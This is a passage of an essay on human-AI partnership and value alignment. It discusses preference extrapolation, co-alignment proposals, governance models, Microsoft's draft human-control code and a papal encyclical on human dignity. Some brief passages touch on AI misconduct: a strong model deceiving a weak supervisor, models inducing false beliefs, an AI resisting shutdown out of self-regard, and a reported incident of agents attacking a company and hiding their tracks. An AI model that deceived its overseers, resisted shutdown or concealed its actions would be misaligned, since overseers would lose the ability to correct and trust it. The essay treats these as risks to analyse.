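David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that an uninformed desire isn't quite a desire for the thing the person will get. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a different marriage from the one she would have. With more information, her desire would better match what she would get. This is a good defense of extrapolating what people would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky's proposal also involves making them cleverer and kinder, which Sobel's argument does much less to justify because those changes alter who is doing the wanting.

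In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. He argues that a person may have to live some lives to judge them, and that living one can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. She can't compare all her possible first kisses, for instance, because after one, the next is no longer a first. Living each life in turn, forgetting it, and recovering all the memories at the end may not solve the problem, because suddenly recalling a life alongside a thousand others is very different from having lived it, and might drive her mad.

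Sobel also worried that such an adviser might look at the ordinary woman she was advising the way people look at their own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. This objection applies well to human-AI mergers. Someone used to perfect recall may see unaided memory as an injury, which is good evidence of how she would feel about losing her implant but not of how life feels to people who never had one.

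The pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author considered whether these objections defeat Yudkowsky's proposal. They suggest a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to remember every life. But three versions could rank A, B and C just as the purists, sharers and delegators do, so the cycle could reappear within one person. Trading might help, since a version that cared little about memory could give way on it in return for something else.

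Their better reply is that the AI doesn't need perfect judgment. Philosophers who define a person's good as what her informed self would want need an answer in every case, while Yudkowsky's AI needs only a good enough estimate. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer gwern, similarly argues that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard that any moral theory would fail. One reader of the outline points out that some lives are easy to compare, giving the example that a day with a good book is better than a day being beaten up by angry baboons. Another reader suggests that when a person's well-informed selves disagree about two lives, neither life may be better.

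These replies work for easy comparisons, which may be enough to rule out disasters, but it is harder to compare a good life with unaided memory to a good life with AI memory.

### When the partner shapes the verdict

Opening a box doesn't change what Fred wants, but talking to an AI every day for years might change what a person wants. That person would then judge the partnership by values it had helped to form.

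In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes a person who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she doesn't, so her preferences can't provide a stable standard. With AI, it seems more likely that a person would prefer whichever life she chose. Suppose a woman would rate two possible lives out of 10 as follows.

| | Rated by the values she would have without AI | Rated by the values she would have with AI |
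|---|---|---|
| Life without AI | 7 | 4 |
| Life with AI | 5 | 8 |

She will be glad whether or not she joins, so a satisfaction survey ten years later would not show whether the partnership is a mutualism. To tell that, someone has to compare the two lives by a single measure, but she has two measures that give different results.

Social scientists call a related problem adaptive preferences. Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, because the fox doesn't notice the change. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have long had very little learn to want little, so their contentment hides how badly off they are. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half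 of the widowers but only about one widow in 40 described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were probably no healthier than the widowers. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who had no clean water and did not protest until a government program encouraged them to expect better.

A woman who can no longer find her way without an AI may decide that she never cared about maps. But adapting preferences to circumstances isn't always a mistake. People who lose the use of their legs often come to value things they used to overlook, and it would be insulting to dismiss their contentment as sour grapes. Circumstances shape everyone's preferences, so that influence alone can't discredit a preference. It is more revealing to ask whether the person could still choose differently, and whether whoever shaped the preference profits from it, as a company that sells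 AI companions often will.

Judging a human-AI partnership by the values people held before it began would stop the AI from shifting the standard in its own favor. Users could write down in advance what would count as failure. But people sometimes change their values for the better. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. People's earlier values should be grounds for delaying a change, but not for vetoing it permanently, because a permanent veto would have preserved much that people were right to abandon.

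Another safeguard is to keep some people outside the union, much as biologists compare hosts that have a symbiont with hosts that lack it. Outsiders aren't neutral, but they can notice changes that insiders have stopped noticing. People who have lived both ways would be even better witnesses. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test, which Sobel describes as trusting the preference of someone fully acquainted with both options. This test works only if people can come back from the union. Outsiders also need a decent life, because if they can't find work or see a doctor without an AI, they will join the union regardless of what they think of it.

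The AI in the partnership also shouldn't be the one to predict what its user would want on reflection. Otherwise a company could claim that its customers would, on reflection, want its more expensive plan. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" is useful here. An AI's prediction that a user will regret a change is a reason to wait, but a prediction that she will be grateful should count for little, since the change itself might produce the gratitude.

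Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that answer. He gives this rule because people predict each other badly and are too willing to interfere for someone's own good, and he would take different precautions with a superintelligent AI. For an assistant that a company sells, the rule for friends seems right.

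### Standards, reasons and written constitutions

Developers have mostly used simpler methods than extrapolation. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from an AI system, and developers train the system to give answers like the preferred ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a record of their choices leaves out the reasons. Preferences also change over time and across contexts, and some values may not fit on a single scale.

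Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an AI should meet standards suited to its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which isn't the same as giving its user whatever she wants. The difference matters a great deal in a long partnership, because an assistant trained only to satisfy its user succeeds if she comes to want whatever it provides. A standard for the role could forbid it to cultivate her dependence even if she would enjoy being dependent, much as professional rules forbid therapists to date their patients.

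Standards of this kind also need less agreement than a collective wish does. Purists, sharers and delegators could all accept that an AI must never alter a stored memory without telling its owner, even if they disagreed about who should have such an AI. But someone has to decide who is affected and gets to negotiate, so a smaller version of the problem of whose wishes count remains.

Another weakness of preference training is that it aims at a fixed target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers collect people's judgments at one time, while users and the world keep changing after the system's release. Collecting new judgments would help with slang or changing manners, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem in a symbiosis, because the system may have influenced those judgments.

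Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose richer representations called thick models of value. Such a model could record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or wants to be healthy so she can be there for her children. It would distinguish a value such as friendship from a fad or an addiction, and a change of mind that someone would endorse on reflection from a drift caused by pressure or manipulation. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about her health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues also want institutions to change along with AI. A platform measures a person's wish for connection as a count of daily users, investors measure it as quarterly revenue, and an AI that serves the company perfectly will pursue the revenue.

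A partnership with AI requires telling endorsed change from manipulation, but a thick model doesn't make this easy. Edelman and colleagues criticize attempts to clean up preferences, such as excluding choices people make while addicted, because these attempts bring in outside judgments about what is good for people. Deciding whether a user's devotion to her AI companion is love or a compulsion requires the same judgments. With thick models, others can at least dispute them. Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without choosing anyone's words, though people are likely to argue more about a grammar of values than about English grammar. The researchers acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

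Companies have meanwhile returned to writing values down. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explains reasons more than it lists rules. This solves part of the problem with lists, because a reason can extend to cases that the author of a rule did not have in mind. For example, the rule "protect the user's privacy" gives an AI no guidance about friends who appear in the user's recorded memories, but an explanation of why privacy matters gives it some basis for deciding how to treat them.

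Yudkowsky's objection that written principles make sense only to a reader who is already human is also weaker now than it was in 2004. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can usually explain why "be kind to Grandma" rules out locking her in. But explaining a value correctly doesn't guarantee acting on it. Edelman and colleagues, writing before the January version appeared, object that plain text leaves too much to the system's interpretation. They warn of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs once used against them. Stating the reason for a principle makes such mistakes less likely, but the system still has to interpret that reason.

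A company that writes a constitution for an AI is choosing values for everyone who will live with the result, which Yudkowsky thought programmers had no special right to do. But people outside the company can read the text, object to it and press for changes. This openness is very valuable in a partnership that may change what people want, as long as they can still form objections without relying on Claude to supply them.

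## Co-alignment of human and AI values

Extrapolation, standards for an AI's role and written constitutions all rely on people to supply the values that AI follows. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Yi Zeng, an AI researcher in Beijing, and his colleagues doubt that this can last. They see no reason why a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, would keep conventional human values. They therefore propose "super co-alignment", in which people and advanced AI shape a common set of values together and both sides change.

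They first argue that people can train an AI by rating its answers only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. One proposed remedy is to have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. Researchers who used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 recovered much of GPT-4's ability. But a strong model might deceive a weak supervisor, and a superintelligence might have no reason to keep accepting supervision.

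### Oversight from outside, empathy from within

Zeng and colleagues want to combine outside oversight with motives that arise inside the AI. The oversight would leave final decisions to people, but automated tools would do most of the checking. These tools would test an AI's values, find the internal cause of a fault, and help correct it. The safeguards would change as AI developed, within some limits that AI must never cross, such as human safety.

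The inner motives would start from a sense of self. The AI would perceive its own body, accumulate experiences, recognize how its actions affect others and know what it can do. It would then develop theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and affective empathy (the ability to share what they feel). Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition and moral reasoning to grow from these abilities, much as they think morality in mammals grew from care for offspring. They want developers to start this work early, while people can still control AI, and they compare it to teaching a child.

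Suppose an AI helps an 82-year-old man live alone. He falls in the bathroom, isn't hurt, and asks the AI not to tell his daughter. An AI with empathy would understand his embarrassment and how upset his daughter would be to find out later. But empathy with both doesn't settle whose wish should come first, and Zeng and colleagues accept that an AI's own sense of justice may not match what people want in such dilemmas. Oversight would settle it, perhaps with a rule that a competent adult decides who hears about his health. Empathy would help with decisions that no rule covers, such as whether to mention the fall in front of a visitor.

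An AI that understands people well can also deceive them well, which is another reason Zeng and colleagues don't rely on inner motives alone. They cite a study in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents.

The proposal is mainly conceptual, and Zeng and colleagues report no new experiments. They cite two earlier studies, each led by a member of their team, in which AI agents with forms of empathy and self-imagination put others' interests before their own in dilemmas, and they describe these results as initial. The studies are some evidence that developers can build such mechanisms, but weak evidence about how a superintelligence with them would behave.

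Zeng and colleagues' argument that AI needs a self is less convincing. They say current AI doesn't really think, because thinking requires a sense of self, and they cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes argued that whoever thinks must exist, which doesn't show that thinking requires a sense of self. By late 2026 it is also odd to deny that a model that finds new algorithms is thinking. Their comparison with mammals has a gap too, because they say moral behavior in mammals depends partly on the fear of separation and exclusion. That fear makes sense for an animal that needs its group, but a superintelligence that needed nobody would have it only if someone built it in.

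### Principles for people, AI and both

Zeng and colleagues summarize a set of principles from an earlier paper:

- **People** should respect life, show empathy, respect AI's privacy, avoid bias and discrimination, take responsibility for what they create, and adapt their laws.
- **Advanced AI** should show empathy and altruism, ensure safety, respect privacy, avoid bias against people and misunderstanding of them, follow common morality, accept mechanisms that constrain it, and protect existence.
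- **Both** should respect values, rights and autonomy, respect different kinds of intelligence, collaborate, trust each other, and promote a sustainable symbiosis.

Zeng and colleagues call this a very initial design, which generations of people and AI should revise together. It would apply only once AI was capable enough to help design it.

Two of these aims conflict. People should respect the AI's privacy, but the proposed oversight works partly by reading the values represented inside it. An employee whose company could inspect her thoughts for disloyalty wouldn't have much privacy. Either the AI goes without privacy until people have good reason to trust it, or people give up one of their best ways of finding out whether to trust it. The principles have no ranking that would settle this, a weakness they share with other lists of values.

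### People as moral learners

The most contentious claim is that people should change their values too. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. One is that human values have faults. The researchers hope a superintelligence would learn kindness from human societies while discarding human bias and selfishness, and presumably people could discard some of these too. The other is that a superintelligence won't accept a human-centered value system, so people who want to live in harmony with it will need values it can share.

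The appeal to human faults treats people as moral learners, who can discover that they have been treating others badly and do better. On this account, a partnership with AI would have to preserve people's ability to learn, rather than any particular value they hold today. That ability includes empathy, openness to argument and enough independence to reject a bad argument. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of the "humane", but his AI would predict where people's reflection would lead, whereas Zeng and colleagues want people to do the learning themselves. Doing the learning themselves seems better for moral learners, as long as the AI learning beside them doesn't do most of the persuading.

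The appeal to harmony has more to do with power than with learning. A person whose neighbor refuses to give up a loud dog may teach himself to tolerate barking, but he hasn't discovered that barking is good. One way to tell learning from yielding to power is to ask whether a change in human values would still make sense if the AI couldn't insist on it. Suppose people come to believe that they shouldn't delete an AI that asks to go on existing. They have learned something if they were persuaded by good evidence that it can suffer, but they have made a concession if they are afraid of what it might do to them. The concession might be wise, but calling it moral progress would make it harder to withdraw.

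### What an AI could gain

Zeng and colleagues expect advanced AI to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity, respect and continued existence. These rights would benefit an AI only if something mattered to it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists things that AI systems need from people, such as data, energy, maintenance, legal permission and social acceptance. A car needs fuel without having interests, so an AI's need for these things doesn't show that it has interests.

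The baseline for judging whether an AI benefits is also a problem. Today's AI systems wouldn't run without people, so an AI with interests would gain from the relationship as long as its existence was better than not existing. That is a low bar, because some farmed cattle might also meet it.

The oversight that Zeng and colleagues propose would work whether or not AI has interests. The empathy might too, since an AI that reliably noticed the old man's embarrassment and spared him would be just as safe to live with if it felt nothing. Zeng and colleagues worry that an AI without real understanding would be aligned only on the surface and would fail in unfamiliar cases. That is a fair worry, but a well-meaning friend can still be forgetful, so feelings don't guarantee reliability either.

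People's duties toward AI are different. Respecting the privacy of a system with no inner life protects nobody, except perhaps the people whose data it holds. People might still do it to placate a powerful system, but changing their values for an AI's sake makes sense only if the AI has interests. The proposal therefore doesn't need AI to have interests if the aim is only safety, but it does if the aim is a society in which both people and AI gain.

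Creating those interests could add to the danger. An AI with no feelings might resist being switched off because it couldn't achieve its goal while off. A sense of self could give it a second reason to resist, if it came to value its own existence.

*SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology* (Kapusta, 2025) proposes treating AI as a "quasi-subject" that deserves respect as a reasoner, while leaving open whether it is conscious and giving people the final say on ethical judgments. People can easily offer this kind of respect, because they can take an argument seriously even if whoever made it gains nothing. But the proposal gives the AI nothing in return for its part in the relationship.

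In its constitution for Claude, as quoted in *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, Anthropic apologizes for any unnecessary burdens it is imposing on Claude if Claude matters morally. The apology does no harm if Claude has no experiences, but it does little good if Claude has them.

### Agreement in the wrong place

The main objection to co-alignment is that if human and AI values can both change, they may converge on values that are bad by human standards. Suppose people think the old man's AI should record 10 percent of his day, while the AI favors 90 percent. Each year, each side moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the other's current view.

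| People move each year | AI moves each year | They end up agreeing on |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the gap | 10% of the gap | 17% of the day |
| 10% of the gap | 10% of the gap | 50% of the day |
| 10% of the gap | 1% of the gap | 83% of the day |

Humans and AI eventually agree completely in all three cases, so their agreement isn't evidence that the result is good. The side that yields less has more influence over the outcome, whether or not it is right. At present AI changes more, because developers can retrain a model much faster than a society's values change. That would reverse if AI became hard to retrain and people spent hours a day talking with it.

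To protect human values, Zeng and colleagues want people to make the ultimate decisions and a superintelligence to remain "fundamentally human-centric". But AI would have helped shape the values of the people making those decisions. Zeng and colleagues also want AI to rebuild its own safety boundaries as human values evolve, so many of the boundaries would change along with the values they protect. Fixed red lines would help, but apart from human safety, they don't specify what those are. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees harmony, and claim only that co-alignment would give a superintelligence good reasons to live peacefully with people.

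Their best reply is that locking in today's values would also lock in today's errors. If the British government had built an AI in 1960 and bound it permanently to the law of that year, the AI would still treat sex between men in England as a crime.

This is a strong argument against locking values in, but it doesn't show that AI should have an equal part in changing them. People can keep the power to revise their values and use AI as an adviser. An AI might identify a law that treats similar cases differently, and people could take years to decide whether the AI was right. A process that can correct errors can also introduce them, so co-alignment needs some way to recover from a change that turns out badly.

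### Reversibility and limits on coupling

Chakraborty proposes a theory of "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI both gain, but only if institutions maintain certain conditions. AI may develop within limits, while people keep authority over goals and important exceptions. When the outcome is uncertain, an AI should prefer actions that people can pause, undo or correct. Chakraborty also wants people to be able to challenge important decisions and several institutions to share oversight so that safety doesn't depend on one of them.

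The model behind this theory scores a society on safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and the AI's freedom to develop, and subtracts a penalty for conflict. It also sets a condition on coupling, which is how strongly humans and AI affect each other.

A simple case with one person and one AI illustrates the condition. Each side receives 1 unit of outside support, loses 1 for every unit it already has, and gains w for every unit the other has. Both settle at 1/(1 − w), which is 2 when w is 0.5 and 10 when w is 0.9. Closer coupling leaves both better off, but they take five times as long to recover from a setback that hits both equally when w is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. When w reaches 1, the gain rate matches the loss rate, and Chakraborty's theorem no longer guarantees a single stable outcome. Governance adds restraint by raising the loss rate. If each side lost 1.5 per unit instead of 1,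 w could safely take any value below 1.5, but at a w of 0.9 both would settle at about 1.7 instead of 10.

Chakraborty also simulated a simplified society under three levels of governance. The coexistence score is high when human well-being, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low.

| Governance | Coexistence | AI domination | Conflict | Recovery time after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
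| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 23.2 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 | 41.4 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 | 67.8 |

In a separate test with 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5 percent ended in coexistence, 40.5 percent in AI domination and 7 percent in a stable state with little benefit. AI's initial level of development mattered most, and AI came to dominate when that level was high. This suggests that limits should be in place before AI is powerful, but the percentages depend on the model's settings and aren't estimates of what will happen.

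The warning about excessive governance needs some caution because the coexistence score counts AI development as good in itself, so a society that restrains AI scores worse partly by definition. Someone who thinks AI has no interests could drop that term and care only about what the development does for people. Excessive governance would still look worse than moderate governance, because it produced more conflict and slower recovery, but the gap might be smaller. Stability also isn't a sign of a good outcome, since in some of the shock tests the society without governance quickly returned to a bad situation with a lot of conflict.

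Reversibility is more useful for actions than for values. If the old man dislikes the camera in his bathroom, he can have it removed. But after ten years he may have adapted to it and no longer want it removed, so nobody will use the right to reverse the decision. Limits on coupling could help earlier, for instance by keeping the camera out until he and others like him have tried less intrusive help.

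### Human control first

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, gives AI no part in setting the values. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* quotes its central claim as "People matter more than AI." Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic, by contrast, says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could come to have moral status.

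The draft puts the Code above the instructions of the business deploying a model, and that business's policies above its users' instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), neither businesses nor users can override the Code's requirements for human control. Models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and must not hide their actions from human auditors. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) adds that models must have no goals of their own and must stop at an agreed point unless someone authorizes them to continue. Microsoft accepts that its systems may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result.

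If Microsoft is right that its models have no interests, the arrangement benefits people and Microsoft, and isn't a mutualism between people and AI. But it avoids the choice between freezing values and letting AI help set them, because people can change their minds and Microsoft can revise the Code to match. Microsoft asked the public for comments on the draft for six weeks and planned to use a revised version to guide models from 2027. The draft was not yet part of any model's training, so nobody knows how well models would follow it.

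"Human control" doesn't specify which humans are in control. Microsoft writes the Code, and a user ranks below both Microsoft and the business that deployed the model. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned test of whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. If the old man wants the AI to decide whether he should sell his house, it should decline. That protects his role in making his own important choices, even though he wants to delegate this one. Microsoft also wants its models to discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment, which could slow the drift in people's values. It admits that measuring human well-being remains an open question.

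Zeng and colleagues would reasonably object that people may not be able to control a superintelligence, whatever its maker has written. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company, and some tried to cover their tracks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the attack was a "warning shot". If control failed, an AI that cared about people would be much safer than one that had merely followed instructions.

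An AI could be both caring and under human control, so the two approaches could be partly combined, but they conflict over what developers should build now. Zeng and colleagues want to give AI a sense of self while people can still control it, whereas Microsoft refuses to design models that imitate consciousness or have goals of their own. Developers could train an AI to notice and avoid harm without trying to give it a self. This would provide some of the protection Zeng and colleagues want without deliberately creating a being with competing claims. If evidence later showed that AI systems had interests anyway, people would have reason to revise Microsoft's rule against AI welfare, and they could do so without first giving AI a vote on human values.

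## The encyclical Magnifica Humanitas on human dignity

Microsoft's claim that people matter more than AI needs a reason, especially if AI becomes better than people at most things. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) gives one that doesn't depend on what people can do. It is his first encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and it runs to 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). Leo released it 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial age, and he hopes to discuss it with people of every belief.

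### A worth that nobody has to earn

Leo's central claim is that people receive their dignity rather than earn it, and that it doesn't depend on their abilities. Dignity here means a worth that forbids treating someone merely as a means. Leo holds that people have it because God made them in his image. A newborn therefore has as much dignity as a Nobel laureate, and a man with advanced dementia has as much as he had at 40.

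Licklider's case for giving people the leading role depended on their being better at it than computers. On Leo's account, a machine could outdo people at everything without lowering their worth, so he doesn't need to find an ability that AI lacks.

Leo also warns people against treating themselves as a project to optimize. The warning applies to someone who lets an AI coach score his sleep, diet and conversations, and who comes to think that a week of low scores makes him a worse human being. Even if the scores are accurate, he is wrong to take them as a measure of his worth, which Leo thinks nobody can raise or lower. The warning can't be an objection to getting fit or learning Italian.

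Leo contrasts an error in an algorithm with an error in a person. When engineers find that a program misreads X-rays, they correct or replace it, and nobody regrets losing the faulty version. A man who has misjudged his brother can be ashamed, apologize and become more patient, and his brother can forgive him. Neither brother would want the man replaced by a version that had never made the mistake. This is a good reason to be patient with people who err, but not to tolerate their errors. A patient wants the surgeon to avoid mistakes, however much the surgeon might learn from them, and an AI system that catches a mistake in time does not diminish the surgeon's dignity.

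### Human limits and the "more than human"

Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives behind the promises of AI. According to *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to live much longer, think better and control their moods. Their descendants might become "posthuman", with abilities far beyond anyone's today. Posthumanism is a looser term, often used for views that deny humans a central or separate place among animals and machines.

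Leo rejects the idea that people become greater by engineering away their limits. He thinks a person's limits, greatness and heart belong together. In Catholic teaching, the heart means the center of a person, where she loves and makes decisions, not just her feelings. He thinks the authentic way to become "more than human" is through grace, which Christians understand as God's free gift of help and of a share in his own life. Musk, in contrast, treats the slowness of human thought as a fault and proposes to fix it by merging with AI.

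Some human limits seem worth keeping, though the reason isn't obvious. When a father with only a few free evenings a week spends one with his daughter, she can tell that he chose her. If he could send a perfect copy of himself to everyone who wanted his company, she would get the same conversation but learn less from it about how much he cares. Illness can also bring out kindness in other people, but that is a terrible reason not to cure it, so anyone who values human limits has to say which ones.

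### What Leo welcomes

Leo calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and he doesn't want people to give it up. He says technology is not in itself hostile to humanity, since technology has been part of human history from the beginning and has greatly improved living conditions. Tools do harm when people don't direct them toward the good. AI differs from earlier tools partly because it now shapes decisions and imaginations throughout daily life.

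He illustrates the choice with two stories from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel have "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". They want to make a name for themselves and end up scattered, unable to understand each other. When Nehemiah rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem, he inspects the ruins, listens to people's concerns and gives each family a section to repair. Both projects need a good deal of technology, but they differ in who takes part and what they are building for. A hospital that asked its nurses and patients where AI would help would be closer to Nehemiah's approach than one that bought a system and told everyone to adapt.

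This also makes the owners of AI part of the problem. Leo observes that states used to guide most innovation, but private companies now drive it, often across borders and with more resources than many governments. Like Brown and Brooks on phones, he thinks people have to consider who controls the device as well as the device itself. He wants regulation but doesn't think it is enough, because people also have to decide what they want the technology for.

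### What a partnership would have to preserve

In Leo's account, a partnership with AI would have to preserve several things besides physical survival, starting with human relationships. Christians believe that God is three persons in one, so humans, made in God's image, are made for life with others. An AI companion could help a shy man practice conversation and then meet people. By Leo's standard, it would fail him if it replaced those people, even if he reported feeling less lonely.

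On this account, symbiosis would also have to preserve life in a body, including dependence on others, aging and death. This rules out more than the other accounts considered so far. A faithful upload of someone's memories would count as survival on the psychological theory of identity, but it would lack much of what Leo thinks makes up a human life.

Conscience has to remain with people too. Suppose a manager dismisses an employee because an AI system ranked him last, and says the decision wasn't hers. The ranking might be fair, but nobody has judged whether dismissing him was right, and he has nobody to argue with. To preserve conscience, the manager would have to judge each dismissal herself and answer for it, which she isn't doing if she approves 40 in an hour.

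Leo also sees work as more than output. A baker earns a living, but he also gets better at something, has colleagues, and feeds people who would miss him. If a machine replaced him and the government paid him his old wage, he would keep his income but might still lose a great deal. The strength of this argument depends on the job. Someone who cleans offices alone at night might happily take the money and find relationships and purpose elsewhere. The argument therefore supports giving people a way to contribute rather than keeping every existing job.

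### If dignity can't be lost

AI can threaten a person's dignity even if nothing can take that dignity away, so dignity can still be a reason to prefer one arrangement to another. The right to vote is similar. When officials turn a citizen away from a polling station because of her race, she still has the right to vote, which is why they have wronged her. She has lost their recognition of the right and the chance to use it.

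The Vatican's 2024 declaration *Dignitas Infinita* distinguishes the dignity people have simply by existing, which nothing can remove, from the dignity of their conduct, their living conditions and their own experience of life. AI could damage the last three.

Suppose a care home gives an AI companion to a woman with dementia. It talks to her all day and she becomes calmer, so her children visit less. A second system ranks the residents by how much they would benefit from physiotherapy, and she comes last. After a few months, a satisfaction survey might show her doing better than ever, yet the staff think of her mainly as a resident who needs little attention. Her dignity is the same as before, but fewer people act as though she has it, and she has hardly any chance to be a mother to her children.

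The account therefore identifies a loss that measures of comfort miss. It is less helpful in deciding who should get physiotherapy, since the home may have only ten hours a week for 30 residents. Their equal dignity doesn't determine how to divide those hours, but it does rule out deciding that her life matters less because she can no longer do much with it.

People can also fail to recognize their own dignity. A translator who loses her work to AI loses income and perhaps, in time, her skill. If she has always believed that her worth came from being good at translating, she will think she has lost her worth too. Leo's claim doesn't replace her income, but it implies that she still has the same worth.

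### How much survives without God

Someone who doesn't believe in God can't accept Leo's reason for human dignity, but might reach much the same conclusion another way. The best-known secular account comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that things have either a price or a dignity. Whatever has a price can be exchanged for something of equal value. People have dignity, so nobody may use a person merely as a means, even for a large gain to others. Kant's principle, like Leo's account and for much the same reasons, would forbid a company from making a lonely customer dependent on a chatbot just to sell him a subscription.

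But Kant based dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles, which infants lack and people with advanced dementia may have lost. Kantians have tried to include them, for example by arguing that they belong to a kind of being that normally has the capacity, but then dignity depends on membership in that kind, which needs its own defense. Kant's account also applies to rational beings in general, so an AI system that could truly govern itself by moral principles would have dignity. On Leo's account, no ability could give it the worth of a human being.

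Human rights law protects everyone without settling where human dignity comes from. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 starts from the equal dignity of all human beings and doesn't mention God. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. The agreement has been very useful, even though governments often break it. But pointing to the agreement may not persuade someone who wants to make an exception.

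There is also a practical reason to keep dignity independent of abilities. If people had to pass a test to have full moral standing, somebody would have to set the test, and those who failed would be the least able to challenge it. Twentieth-century governments that ranked human lives by fitness used those rankings to decide whom to sterilize and kill. Even without a theory of where human worth comes from, a nonbeliever can conclude that nobody should have that power and refuse to rank people. This seems a strong reason to adopt Leo's rule and treat everyone as having equal dignity, but it doesn't show that they have it.

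So most of the protections can be justified without belief in God, but the reasons for valuing human limits depend more on it. A believer can trust that a life of weakness and aging has a purpose she can't see, while a nonbeliever has to judge each limit by its effects on people's lives. Some limits will turn out to have no value by that standard.

### Habermas on writing one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas looked for a secular reason not to remake people. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued against parents choosing genetic enhancements for their children. He based his argument on the ability to see oneself as the author of one's own life, which everyone needs to pursue their own idea of the good life. He didn't want to rely on any one such idea, because citizens of a free society disagree about it.

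According to Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas argues that parents can't assume a child would consent to an enhancement, since a reasonable person might refuse it. A daughter whose parents designed her to be a musician may grow up seeing herself as partly their project. In a passage quoted in New Humanist's *Getting better all the time*, Habermas says that enhancement can tie her to "irreversible intentions of third parties", so that she no longer sees herself as the "undivided author" of her life. He also thinks it would upset the equality between people, because one of them would have designed the other. He wants people to be able to see themselves as grown rather than made.

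The obvious objection is that nobody chooses their own genes, so parents who select their child's genes take no choice away from her. The philosopher John Harris adds that parents and teachers already shape children's diet, schooling and values, and that if such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. Genes also don't fix the course of a life, since a girl with a talent for music can still become a plumber.

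Some of these objections misread Habermas. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, argues that many liberal critics do this, though he thinks defenders of enhancement can still answer Habermas. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* points out that Habermas knows human nature can change and doesn't ask people to preserve it just because it is what we have now. It also matters that he calls genetic changes "irreversible", because a daughter can argue with her parents about violin lessons and give them up, but she can't undo a genetic change they chose for her. Bostrom replies that future people will have better technology than their parents had, so they could undo a change they disliked. That may be true of some changes, but it would be little comfort to an adult whose character had formed around one.

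Habermas wrote about genes, but his worry may fit AI better. Suppose parents give their three-year-old an AI tutor with instructions to raise a violinist. Unlike a gene, the tutor can detect when she loses interest and find a way to revive it. By 18 she may love the violin and be unable to tell how much of that love the tutor produced. An implant that its manufacturer can update would be stranger still, because the manufacturer could keep shaping the person for as long as she had it.

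His argument is much weaker against adults who choose AI for themselves. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* notes that it doesn't count against people who modify themselves as part of their own plans. Herissone-Kelly (2012), in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, tries to extend it to them. He observes that part of the point of many actions is to do them oneself. If he ran a four-minute mile with motorized casings on his legs, he would have missed the point of running it. He suspects the same would be true if he had his genes altered to give him the potential and then trained hard. He suggests that an action is fully a person's own only if it comes from abilities that neither she nor anyone else has wholly chosen.

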